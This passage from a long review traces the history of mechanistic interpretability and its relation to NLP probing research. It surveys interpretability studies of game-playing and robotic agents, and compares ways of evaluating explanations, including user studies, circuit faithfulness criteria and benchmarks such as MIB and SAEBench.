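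The newcomers also had their own recruitment and funding. From 2021, the training programme MATS became a main route into interpretability for people without a background in machine learning. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, gave millions of dollars in research grants. A student could therefore enter the field, find a mentor and get funding without meeting the researchers who had worked on the same questions since 2016.

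The two groups clashed once the newcomers began submitting papers to academic conferences. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work. Another language researcher joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". For example, a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a co-author of the transformer papers, credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although two teams had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

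Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, and their evidence for the quarrel is mostly social media posts. The posts show that prominent researchers were annoyed, but not how many others agreed. Still, Saphra and Wiegreffe discussed their account with Olah and Nanda, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the dispute similarly.

### The newcomers' case

The newcomers acknowledged earlier work. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues wrote that they were following the lead of earlier papers on attention heads, and that most of their mathematical observations were not new. They thought their work differed mainly in its goal, which was "an end-to-end mechanistic account" of how a model works, whereas earlier researchers had described what individual heads attend to. They covered the large literature on probes in one paragraph, admitted that they could not do it justice, and referred readers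 to a review.

Induction heads support the claim that mechanistic interpretability had a different method. Research on them explained how two attention heads work together, which went beyond earlier studies of single heads, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say that it excited language researchers too. The claim is weaker for probes and activation patching, which both communities used for similar purposes. In his guide, Nanda avoided a strict definition of mechanistic interpretability and wrote that it "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste, which describes a community better than a method.

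Nanda also tried to interest academic researchers in the field, and in 2023 he reworked a study for peer review with that aim. At a BlackboxNLP panel that year, he conceded that mechanistic researchers had not engaged with the specialized NLP conferences. This was partly because the conferences restricted sharing papers before review, which discouraged people. They have since relaxed those rules.

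Insiders and outsiders tell the history differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, names Olah as one of the first to try to understand the inside of neural networks systematically, though he acknowledges that this view reflects what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Barez and colleagues go back much further, to work such as Jeffrey Elman's 1991 study, which followed the activations of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. Both accounts can be true if Olah's contribution was to organize a research programme around the older idea of looking inside a network.

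### What "mechanistic" means now

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of "mechanistic". The same piece of research can qualify under one and not under another.

| Sense | What counts | A study using only probes | A saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No | No |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals | Yes | Usually not |
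| Narrow cultural | Work by members of the mechanistic interpretability community | Depends on who did it | Depends on who did it |
| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI, especially language models | Yes | Yes |

In its broadest sense, "mechanistic interpretability" includes even the method Olah wanted to distinguish his work from. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that money and enthusiasm contributed to this broadening, since researchers could appeal to students and funders by calling their work mechanistic.

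Some researchers want to restore the strict meaning of "mechanistic". Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed four conditions, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out. A mechanistic explanation must concern the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false. A probe alone fails the third condition, and the usual account of induction heads may fail it too, because it does not explain how the rest of the model contributes to the prediction.

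By 2026 the term was mostly used in its broad technical sense. Barez and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour, and use the term to bring together communities that had worked separately. Their survey covers probes as well as circuits, and Saphra is one of its authors. The original ambition of understanding a network completely is now one of six approaches they describe. In another, which they call pragmatic, researchers judge work by how useful it is for particular safety tasks.

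### The evidence on reinforcement learning

The split between mechanistic researchers and language researchers is well documented because the two groups studied the same models, used overlapping methods and argued in public. That split does not explain why mechanistic researchers had so little contact with people who explained reinforcement-learning agents. Forums, separate funding and recruitment from outside academia could have kept them apart too, but Saphra and Wiegreffe's history covers two communities that both worked on language models.

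In 2024, Bereska and Gavves called for mechanistic interpretability to expand into areas including reinforcement learning. This is a small piece of direct evidence that reinforcement learning had received little attention, although some researchers had already looked for circuits in game-playing agents. It is unclear from their call whether mechanistic researchers had rejected saliency maps for Atari agents and policy summaries or had never come across them. Answering that requires evidence about whom the two groups cited, where they published and whether anyone worked in both.

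## Looking inside game-playing agents, 2020 to 2025

Some mechanistic researchers did study agents. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) was one of the earliest such studies. It appeared in Distill, the online journal that had published *Zoom In* earlier that year, and Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah worked on both papers.

### What a CoinRun agent responds to

In the video game CoinRun, the player runs past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates each level at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few levels. Hilton and colleagues trained a network that receives one small image at a time and has no memory. It outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. Since the coin is the only reward, this estimate is roughly the agent's chance of finishing the level.

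To find out which objects raised or lowered the estimate, the researchers worked with activations aᵢ in a middle layer instead of pixels:

contribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × average sensitivity of the estimate to aᵢ

The researchers took the average while scaling all the layer's activations up from 0 to their actual values. The contributions then add up to the difference between the network's estimate and what it would estimate with the whole layer at 0. A program grouped activations that tended to contribute together, and the researchers labelled each group, or feature, by looking at the images that activated it most. They found features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

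The agent failed about one level in 200, and the features often showed why. In one case, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw, and the agent, unable to remember the buzzsaw, drifted towards it in mid-air. In another, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for one frame because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background.

To test the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that later layers could no longer receive a given feature. Suppose the buzzsaw feature lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (2, 1). Their dot product is 2, so the edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no buzzsaw component. If the label is right, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. The researchers ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused its failures.

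| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The labels predicted how the agent would fail, which is much stronger evidence than a saliency map. But the edited agent still avoided more buzzsaws than the original agent did when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have had other ways to detect them.

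Hilton and colleagues could find clear features only when they trained the agent on many levels. Their diversity hypothesis is that features tend to be interpretable if and only if the training situations are varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but not their appearance, which would explain why the clear features were objects. To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's features made sense. The average rose from 20% with 100 levels to 84% with 100,000. Over the same range, the share of new levels that the agents completed rose from about 63% to 99%.

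The ratings are weak evidence. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%. The raters could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues called their hypothesis "highly unproven", but if it is right, agents that memorize a fixed game, like the Amidar agent in DARPA's programme, are poor subjects for this kind of research.

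### Redirecting the maze agent

A feature for coins doesn't prove that an agent is trying to reach coins. When other researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, agents that had always found it at the end of the level ran past it. Similarly, the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied sometimes ignored the cheese and went to the corner where the cheese had been during training.

They first looked for a pattern in its behaviour. In about 5,000 mazes, the agent came to a square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they took the number of steps into account. That distance should not affect an agent that only plans routes, so seeing the cheese nearby apparently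 helped to trigger the pursuit.

Next, they tested the eleven groups of activations that seemed to track the cheese. They replaced these activations with ones from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the square where the routes split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The activations therefore mainly encoded the cheese's position, along with something else that had a weaker effect.

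Mini and colleagues could also give the network a false position for the cheese. They removed the cheese, raised one activation at a chosen location, and calculated the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path there, which made long and short paths comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the mean was 0.647 when they changed one group and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. Putting real cheese at the location worked better, so they had not found everything the network used to locate it.

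In another intervention, researchers calculated the difference between an agent's activations in a maze with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to. Researchers can therefore control part of an agent's behaviour without understanding how it weighs one goal against another.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

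AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program that tries out future moves. It learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues asked whether the network had nevertheless learned concepts that people use. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, co-wrote the paper.

They took concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for things like king safety, and added 116 of their own. They trained probes to predict these concepts from each layer's activations at many points in AlphaZero's training. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers. They scored the numerical concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

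After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe halfway through the network could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75. Many concepts became much easier to predict with probes after about 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. Another probe could detect whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move, and its accuracy kept rising through the layers. McGrath and colleagues took this as a sign that the network itself calculated at least one move ahead, without help from the search program.

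They also learned from the probes' mistakes. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe's evaluation was better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula didn't need to account for a half-finished queen exchange because its search would play out the rest, but accounting for it was more useful in AlphaZero's network.

None of this shows that AlphaZero used the concepts to choose its moves, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that their probes measured only correlation. They also explained that testing for causation would be difficult because changing one concept in a position can change others. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

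### Reading a chess network's future moves

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did intervene in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, with its search program switched off. Its network is a transformer about the size of GPT-2 small, and it treats each of the 64 squares like a token in a language model. The square where a piece would land was therefore an obvious place to look for a future move.

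The researchers wanted positions in which rules of thumb would fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself could not, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook does not go there until two moves later. They tested this in three ways.

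1. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time.
2. They looked for attention heads that carry information between the squares of future and present moves, and blocked these connections.
3. They trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, using the activations on each square and on the landing square of the first move.

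They measured the effect of an intervention by the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's landing square and the altered one, the most important of the other squares had an average effect of 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

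One attention head often carried information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. Setting this connection to 0 reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe found the third move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

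Together, these results are good evidence of look-ahead. The probe shows that the activations contain the future move, and the interventions show that information on that move's square affects the current move. But Jenner and colleagues had chosen puzzles likely to require look-ahead, so their results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. Sacrifices were also unusually common in these puzzles, and the effects were weaker when the opponent did not immediately capture the piece that had just moved. The researchers could not say exactly how the look-ahead works or why the opponent's reply seemed to matter so little, and they had not tested whether Leela compares different lines of play.

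Cruz (2025) studied a chess neural network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and reported that it considers several lines of play and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

### Writing a new plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) examined an agent that had learned the game by trial and error. Unlike AlphaZero, the agent had no search program and no model of the rules.

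They first trained probes to predict, for each square, in which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions form a route across the puzzle for the agent and for each box. The researchers found that, as the network processed the same position several times, it extended routes from both the boxes and the targets and revised those that would not work.

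A linear probe can also be used to change an agent's plan, because its weights give a direction in the network's activations for each answer. To make the agent take a longer route, the researchers added a direction, such as the one for "step right", to the activations on a few squares. The agent often followed the route they had chosen. This is more direct evidence that they had read the activations correctly than the chess experiments gave, because those interventions had mostly damaged a plan and made the right move less likely.

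Taufeeque and colleagues, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of the mechanism in the same type of network. They identified groups of activations that store a planned direction for each square, and weights that extend a path from one square to the next. The strength of the activations helps determine which of two competing paths survives. This explains how the network builds a plan as well as where it stores one, but only as a partial account of a small network that plays one game.

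### Solutions the network finds but does not play

An agent may not follow a plan found inside its network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied earlier. They worked out which move the network would choose if they switched off all the layers after a given point. In thousands of puzzles, the right move was the network's first choice in a middle layer but not in its final output.

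Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests on them. The look-ahead still worked, since the landing square of the third move had an unusually large effect and probes could predict the move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. But 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

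The researchers suspected that the last layers favoured cautious play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. When they changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. This supports their explanation, although they did not find the mechanism behind the caution.

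This result limits what anyone can conclude from the other studies of planning. Someone who had found Leela's look-ahead and verified it by intervention would still have predicted the wrong move in these puzzles. Watching the network play would have been enough to reveal the mistake.

### Larger agents in Minecraft and robotics

In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) tried similar methods on VPT, a 250-million-parameter agent that plays Minecraft. VPT first learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing and was then trained with reinforcement learning. It can make a diamond pickaxe, which takes it three to ten minutes, even though its attention heads cover only about the last six seconds.

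The heads mostly attended to the last few frames and to a few earlier ones, such as the message that appears when the agent has made a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues suggested that these frames help the agent keep track of which stage it has reached, but called this speculative. Setting the outputs of the attention heads to 0, one at a time, changed the agent's actions only when it was already uncertain what to do.

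Their most striking result came from testing their suspicion that VPT recognized trees by superficial features. They trapped a villager in brown clothes under some leaves, and in about 30% of runs the agent punched the villager to death, apparently treating it as a tree trunk. When they allowed attacks only if the agent was at least 99% certain, it left the villager alone but got stuck trying to dig and could not finish its task.

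*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* tested whether researchers could control robots through concepts a model had learned from language. Its method finds the words each neuron makes more likely and groups neurons whose words have similar meanings, such as "slow". It then holds the activations in one group at a fixed value while the robot works. In simulation, fixing the "fast" groups produced movements 28% larger on average than fixing the "slow" groups.

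The researchers then used a real robot arm. When it put a toy penguin in a basket, activating the "low" group kept its path lower than adding the word "low" to its instructions did. Activating the "high" group made little difference. In the speed test, activating the "slow" group made the model's proposed movements smaller, but the arm carried out only the unaltered model's movements, so the test did not show whether the robot could complete the task at the slower speed.

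### Why so few people did this

Methods developed for image classifiers and language models were hard to apply to game-playing agents. Hilton and colleagues tried to generate images that would strongly activate their network's features, a standard technique for image classifiers, and got clouds of colour. Jucys and colleagues describe further problems. A researcher can give a language model two sentences that differ by one word, but recreating almost the same moment in a game is much harder. Agents may also act differently in identical situations. VPT once picked up some logs it needed and then dropped them, and the researchers had to run more than 500 further episodes before it did so again. Researchers also had few large agents to study, because companies had not released some of the most advanced ones.

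Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since some games are easier to study than language. Jenner and colleagues chose chess partly because people already know what good reasoning in chess looks like. Several of these studies also used agents mainly to answer general questions about neural networks, such as whether they learn to plan or pursue goals. One clear example may be enough to answer such a question, which leaves researchers little reason to study many more agents.

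The studies differ in how much they drew on explainable reinforcement learning.

| Study | Earlier work on explaining agents that it cites | Test with users |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton and colleagues | Saliency maps for Atari agents | No |
| McGrath and colleagues | Saliency maps, reward differences, action influence models and key moments in an agent's behaviour | No |
| Mini and colleagues | Two studies of agents' internals and a general review | No |
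| Jenner and colleagues | Studies of AlphaZero's internals | No |
| Jucys and colleagues | Several surveys and methods | No |
| *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* | One survey and two studies of learned robot policies | No |

Some mechanistic researchers knew the literature on explainable reinforcement learning well. Stephanie Milani, who led a survey of that literature, also co-authored the Minecraft study. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview by a researcher who had read the field for a thesis, discusses probes and circuits alongside saliency maps and methods that select examples of behaviour. It notes that researchers had mostly applied mechanistic methods to models trained by supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answers.

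None of these studies tested whether a person who had seen an agent's plan, or a map of its features, could predict the agent's next move better than someone who had only watched it play. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) came closest. It extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and had four of the world's top grandmasters study positions that illustrated them, to test whether experts could learn chess from the network.

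## What each field counts as a good explanation

Jenner and colleagues tested their explanation of a chess network by changing the network's activations, which can show whether an explanation is true of the network. Amir and Amir tested their summaries of Pac-Man agents by having people choose which agent should play for them. This can show whether an explanation helps people. An explanation can pass either test and fail the other.

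### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that evaluations of interpretability mostly came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation. (A year later, Doshi-Velez helped to define policy summarization.)

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example with the delivery robot |
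|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who know the real work | The real task, or part of it | Office managers decide where the robot may work |
| Human-grounded | Almost anyone | A simplified task | Volunteers predict the robot's next move |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formal measure that stands in for quality | A program counts the rules in a decision tree |

Experiments on the real task give the strongest evidence but cost the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought formal measures were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them. For example, counting a decision tree's rules makes sense if someone has already shown that people understand shorter trees better. They also accepted formal measures for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

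They involved people because they thought explanations matter most when designers can't fully specify what they want. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, so a person has to judge whether its reasoning is sound. A machine that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, because people understand the problem well and have tested the solution in practice.

Language researchers later used the third level, functionally grounded evaluation, somewhat differently. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) uses the term for checking how well an explanation reflects the model. An explanation can reflect a model perfectly and still be unreadable, so this check no longer substitutes for a test on people. The survey also found that researchers in the field rarely tested explanations in real applications.

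### What people can do with an explanation

Researchers who explain agents have several ways to test people's understanding.

| Test | What the participant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predicts the agent's next move | The move may be easy to guess and reveal little about a long run |
| Goal | Picks the agent's goal from a list | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
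| Counterfactual | Says what would have to change for the agent to act differently | Some explanations already contain the answer |
| Choice of agent | Picks the better of two agents | People can choose correctly without knowing why |
| Fault-finding | Reports flaws in the agent's reasoning | Researchers need a list of the real flaws |
| Rating | Reports trust, satisfaction or understanding | The result is only an opinion |

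In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) objected that researchers who did test explanations on people usually relied on ratings. Ratings can change with the wording of a question or the mix of participants, and they don't show whether an explanation helps with its intended task. Gyevnar and Towers still wanted researchers to collect ratings, because a gap between participants' confidence and their accuracy is a warning sign. They also recommended including a group that receives no explanation, or only a description of the agent's next action.

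Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) measured that gap in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. One hundred people then saw explanations of the agents' decisions and picked each agent's goal from the four. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation and rated their understanding from 1 to 5.

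| Explanation | Correct answers | Average self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For instance, people most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots.

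The study is better evidence against ratings than for any particular method. Mark Towers had helped develop the two most successful methods, some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and there was no group without an explanation. But the mismatch between ratings and accuracy is consistent with Septon and colleagues' earlier finding that reward bars improved people's answers without making them more confident or satisfied.

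Explainable reinforcement learning has not consistently judged explanations by a human standard either. Towers and colleagues cite a survey by Milani and colleagues in which only 16 of 74 papers included a user study. Some researchers also object in principle to relying on people. *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that too much human evaluation can reward explanations for being persuasive, and instead measures their fidelity to the agent and their stability.

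### After-Action Review for AI

A good explanation may also fail because people don't know how to use it. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, worried that two people might reach different verdicts on the same agent just because they had gone about the assessment differently. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s and which Full Spectrum Command had included for its simulated soldiers. In their version, a facilitator guides one assessor through seven steps:

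1. The facilitator explains the situation and the rules of the review.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objectives.
3. The assessor says what should happen in the next few rounds.
4. The assessor watches those rounds and describes what happened.
5. The assessor suggests why it happened, and then sees the agent's explanation.
6. The assessor says whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them, and what they would change.
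7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for other decisions, the assessor sums up what they have learned about the agent.

The third step makes assessors commit themselves before they see what the agent does, so they are less likely to accept its choice passively.

The researchers tried the procedure on an agent that played a strategy game built in StarCraft II. Every 30 seconds, the agent chose what to buy by predicting how the game would develop after different purchases. Its explanation showed these predictions as a tree of future game states, which assessors could compare with what happened.

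*From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues) describes a study of 22 students, half of whom saw only the first level of the tree. Those who saw the full tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, and the others made 20. Some of this difference may be because the full tree gave students more to comment on.

A later experiment tested the procedure. Two groups received the same explanations and looked for flaws in the agent's reasoning, but only one group followed the review. The researchers had a list of ten flaws that had arisen naturally. People who followed the review reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also had significantly higher recall (the share of the ten flaws they found) and precision (the share of their reports that described real flaws).

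Reporting more problems could have increased recall by luck, but it probably wouldn't have increased precision too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the procedure helped people judge the agent. It doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, since both groups had them.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is a claim about which parts of a network produce a behaviour, and readers' satisfaction cannot confirm it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three criteria for testing such claims. They applied these to their own circuit of 26 attention heads for the names task, in which GPT-2 small has to finish a sentence about John and Mary with "Mary".

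To run the circuit alone, they left the model's MLPs in place and replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They then measured how much higher "Mary" scored than "John". In the formulas below, F is the average of this difference, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, K is a set of heads removed from it, and \ means "without".

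- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs like the whole model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the two stay alike whichever of the circuit's heads the researcher removes from both, so |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every K.
- **Minimality:** every head v matters in at least one test, so there is some K for which removing v as well makes a large difference to F(C \ K).

Suppose a model has three heads. Heads 1 and 2 can each produce a difference of 4 alone, together they still produce 4, and head 3 has no effect.

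| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Is it minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Heads 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Heads 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | No, because head 3 never matters |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. But removing head 1 reduces the first circuit's score to 0, while the model still scores 4 because of head 2. Someone who trusted this circuit would wrongly expect the model to fail without head 1.

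The whole model had a difference of 3.56, and Wang and colleagues' circuit fell short of that by 0.46 (its faithfulness gap), so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. The circuit seemed complete when they removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type. But when they searched for the most damaging set to remove, they found a completeness gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score. Judged by faithfulness alone, a simpler circuit that left out several types of head would have seemed the better explanation, because its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, but the random removals showed it was less complete.

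They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit works by detecting which name appears twice, so they added a sentence that repeated "Mary". GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. This supports their account, although they acknowledged that someone could have found the weakness without the circuit.

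### Benchmarks for circuits

Different teams measured faithfulness in different ways, which made their methods hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark with shared tasks and models. It uses the same kind of ratio as activation patching:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Each term is a difference in scores, and "nothing" means the researcher has replaced the activations of every component. If the whole model scores 4 and the empty circuit 0, a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer might score 5, giving a faithfulness of 1.25. This is a good result for a researcher looking for the parts that help the model, but anyone trying to reproduce the model's behaviour should count the extra 0.25 as an error. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores. They also average over many circuit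 sizes, because a large enough circuit will always match the model.

On their measure of error, where 0 is best, the best method scored 0.02 for the names task in GPT-2 small, and randomly chosen circuits scored 0.75. For difficult school science questions in the larger Llama-3.1 8B, the best method scored 0.18 and random circuits scored 0.74.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether researchers have found where a model stores a particular piece of information. When adding 17 and 25, for instance, a model may store that it has to carry a 1. Researchers replace the activations they think hold the carry with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If they have found the right activations, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Methods trained to find a specified variable did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's neurons.

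BlackboxNLP, the workshop founded by the older community of language researchers, ran a competition on this benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects.

Even a faithful circuit may apply only to a narrow type of input. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits for the names task on differently worded sentences. When limited to 5% of GPT-2's connections, one method found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.07 on sentences with two people and −0.62 on sentences with three. Other methods and circuit sizes may do better, but a score from one template does not show how a model handles names in general.

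### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

Autoencoders are harder to evaluate, because nobody has a list of the features a language model uses. Researchers had mostly compared how accurately autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 autoencoders with eight measures. One measure tests whether changing a few features can switch a model's answer for Paris's country from France to Japan without changing its answer that people there speak French.

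In tests, autoencoders that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on practical tasks. One design reconstructed activations slightly worse than others but was much better at separating concepts. Simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of the tasks.

A year later, Chanin (2026), who co-wrote SAEBench, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. At some settings, both gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained.

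Chanin also trained four similar designs three times each, from different random starts. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different design ranked best in each run. A researcher who ran the test once could easily mistake luck for an improvement. The most reliable measure of concepts used 113 datasets, compared with five in an earlier version.

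### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building the right answer into the system. Greydanus and colleagues did this when they trained Atari agents to rely on hint pixels. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to contain a known circuit for the names task, then measured how often a method ranked a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

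Patching each connection individually scored only 0.28 on this model, although it had the best error score on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that testing connections separately misses how they interact. A method that finds faithful circuits in one model may therefore fail to find the real circuit in another.

Chanin's work on autoencoders used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. At some settings, one of the two rejected measures tended to give higher scores to autoencoders that recovered the features less well.

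A planted flaw can also test people and methods together. One group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and other teams look for the flaw without knowing what it is. To succeed, a team needs explanations that are accurate and clear enough to act on. Giving only some teams access to the model's activations would show how much that access helps. But a flaw added on purpose may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training. The ten flaws in the after-action study were more realistic in this respect, but with natural flaws researchers can never be sure their list is complete.

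### One explanation, two tests

Suppose a manager must decide whether a delivery robot may work on a new floor, where the corridors are often empty. Someone explains that the robot turns left because there is a cart in the corridor. A mechanistic researcher tests this explanation by setting the robot's cart-detecting unit to 0. A researcher who studies users asks the manager to predict ten of the robot's moves, all at junctions with a cart.

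| Explanation | Forcing the unit to 0 | Manager's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| "Because of the cart", for the robot that responds to carts | The robot goes straight, as expected | 10 of 10 correct |
| "Because of the cart", for the robot that always turns left | The robot still turns left | 10 of 10 correct |

For the second robot, the explanation is persuasive but false. The manager might approve the robot for the new floor and then find it taking detours around empty corridors.

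Now suppose the first robot's network spreads the same computation over 3,000 connections, and the manager gets an accurate diagram of them instead of the sentence. The diagram passes every test of faithfulness, but the manager can't read it and has to guess the robot's moves.

A defender of user studies could reply that the prediction test was badly designed. If five of the ten corridors had been empty, the manager would have got five predictions wrong for the second robot, and the false explanation would have failed. The diagram would rightly have failed too, because the manager still couldn't make the decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim's strongest argument for testing explanations on the real task is that it directly measures how well an explanation serves its purpose.

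The mechanistic researcher's best answer is that this works only if someone thinks to include empty corridors, whereas forcing the unit to 0 revealed the problem without them. But this answer assumes the researcher has found all the relevant parts of the network, and Wang and colleagues' search for damaging sets of heads shows how hard it is to be sure of that.

### The complaint about usefulness

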